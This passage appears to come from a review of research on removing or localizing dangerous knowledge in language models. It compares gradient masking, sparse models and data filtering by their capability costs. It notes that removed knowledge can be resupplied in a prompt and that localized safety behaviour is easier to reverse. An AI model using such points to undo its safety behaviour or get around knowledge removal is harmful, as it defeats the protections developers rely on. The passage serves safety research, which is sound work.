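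How much capability a model loses depends on the method. Selective gradient masking reduced performance on general knowledge by as much as a 5 per cent cut in compute would, and on subjects related to biology by as much as a 38 per cent cut. Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Ghosal and colleagues found no such loss of capability at 1 billion weights, but they did not test substantially larger models. Even after knowledge is removed, a user can supply it again in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to be vulnerable to this, as filtered models are.

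A known location can also be a weakness. Lin and colleagues found that behaviours concentrated in this way, including safety behaviour, are easier to reverse. They suggest either leaving the fine-tuned changes spread through the network, which gives up the known location, or not releasing the compressed model, which keeps the location for the developer's own use.
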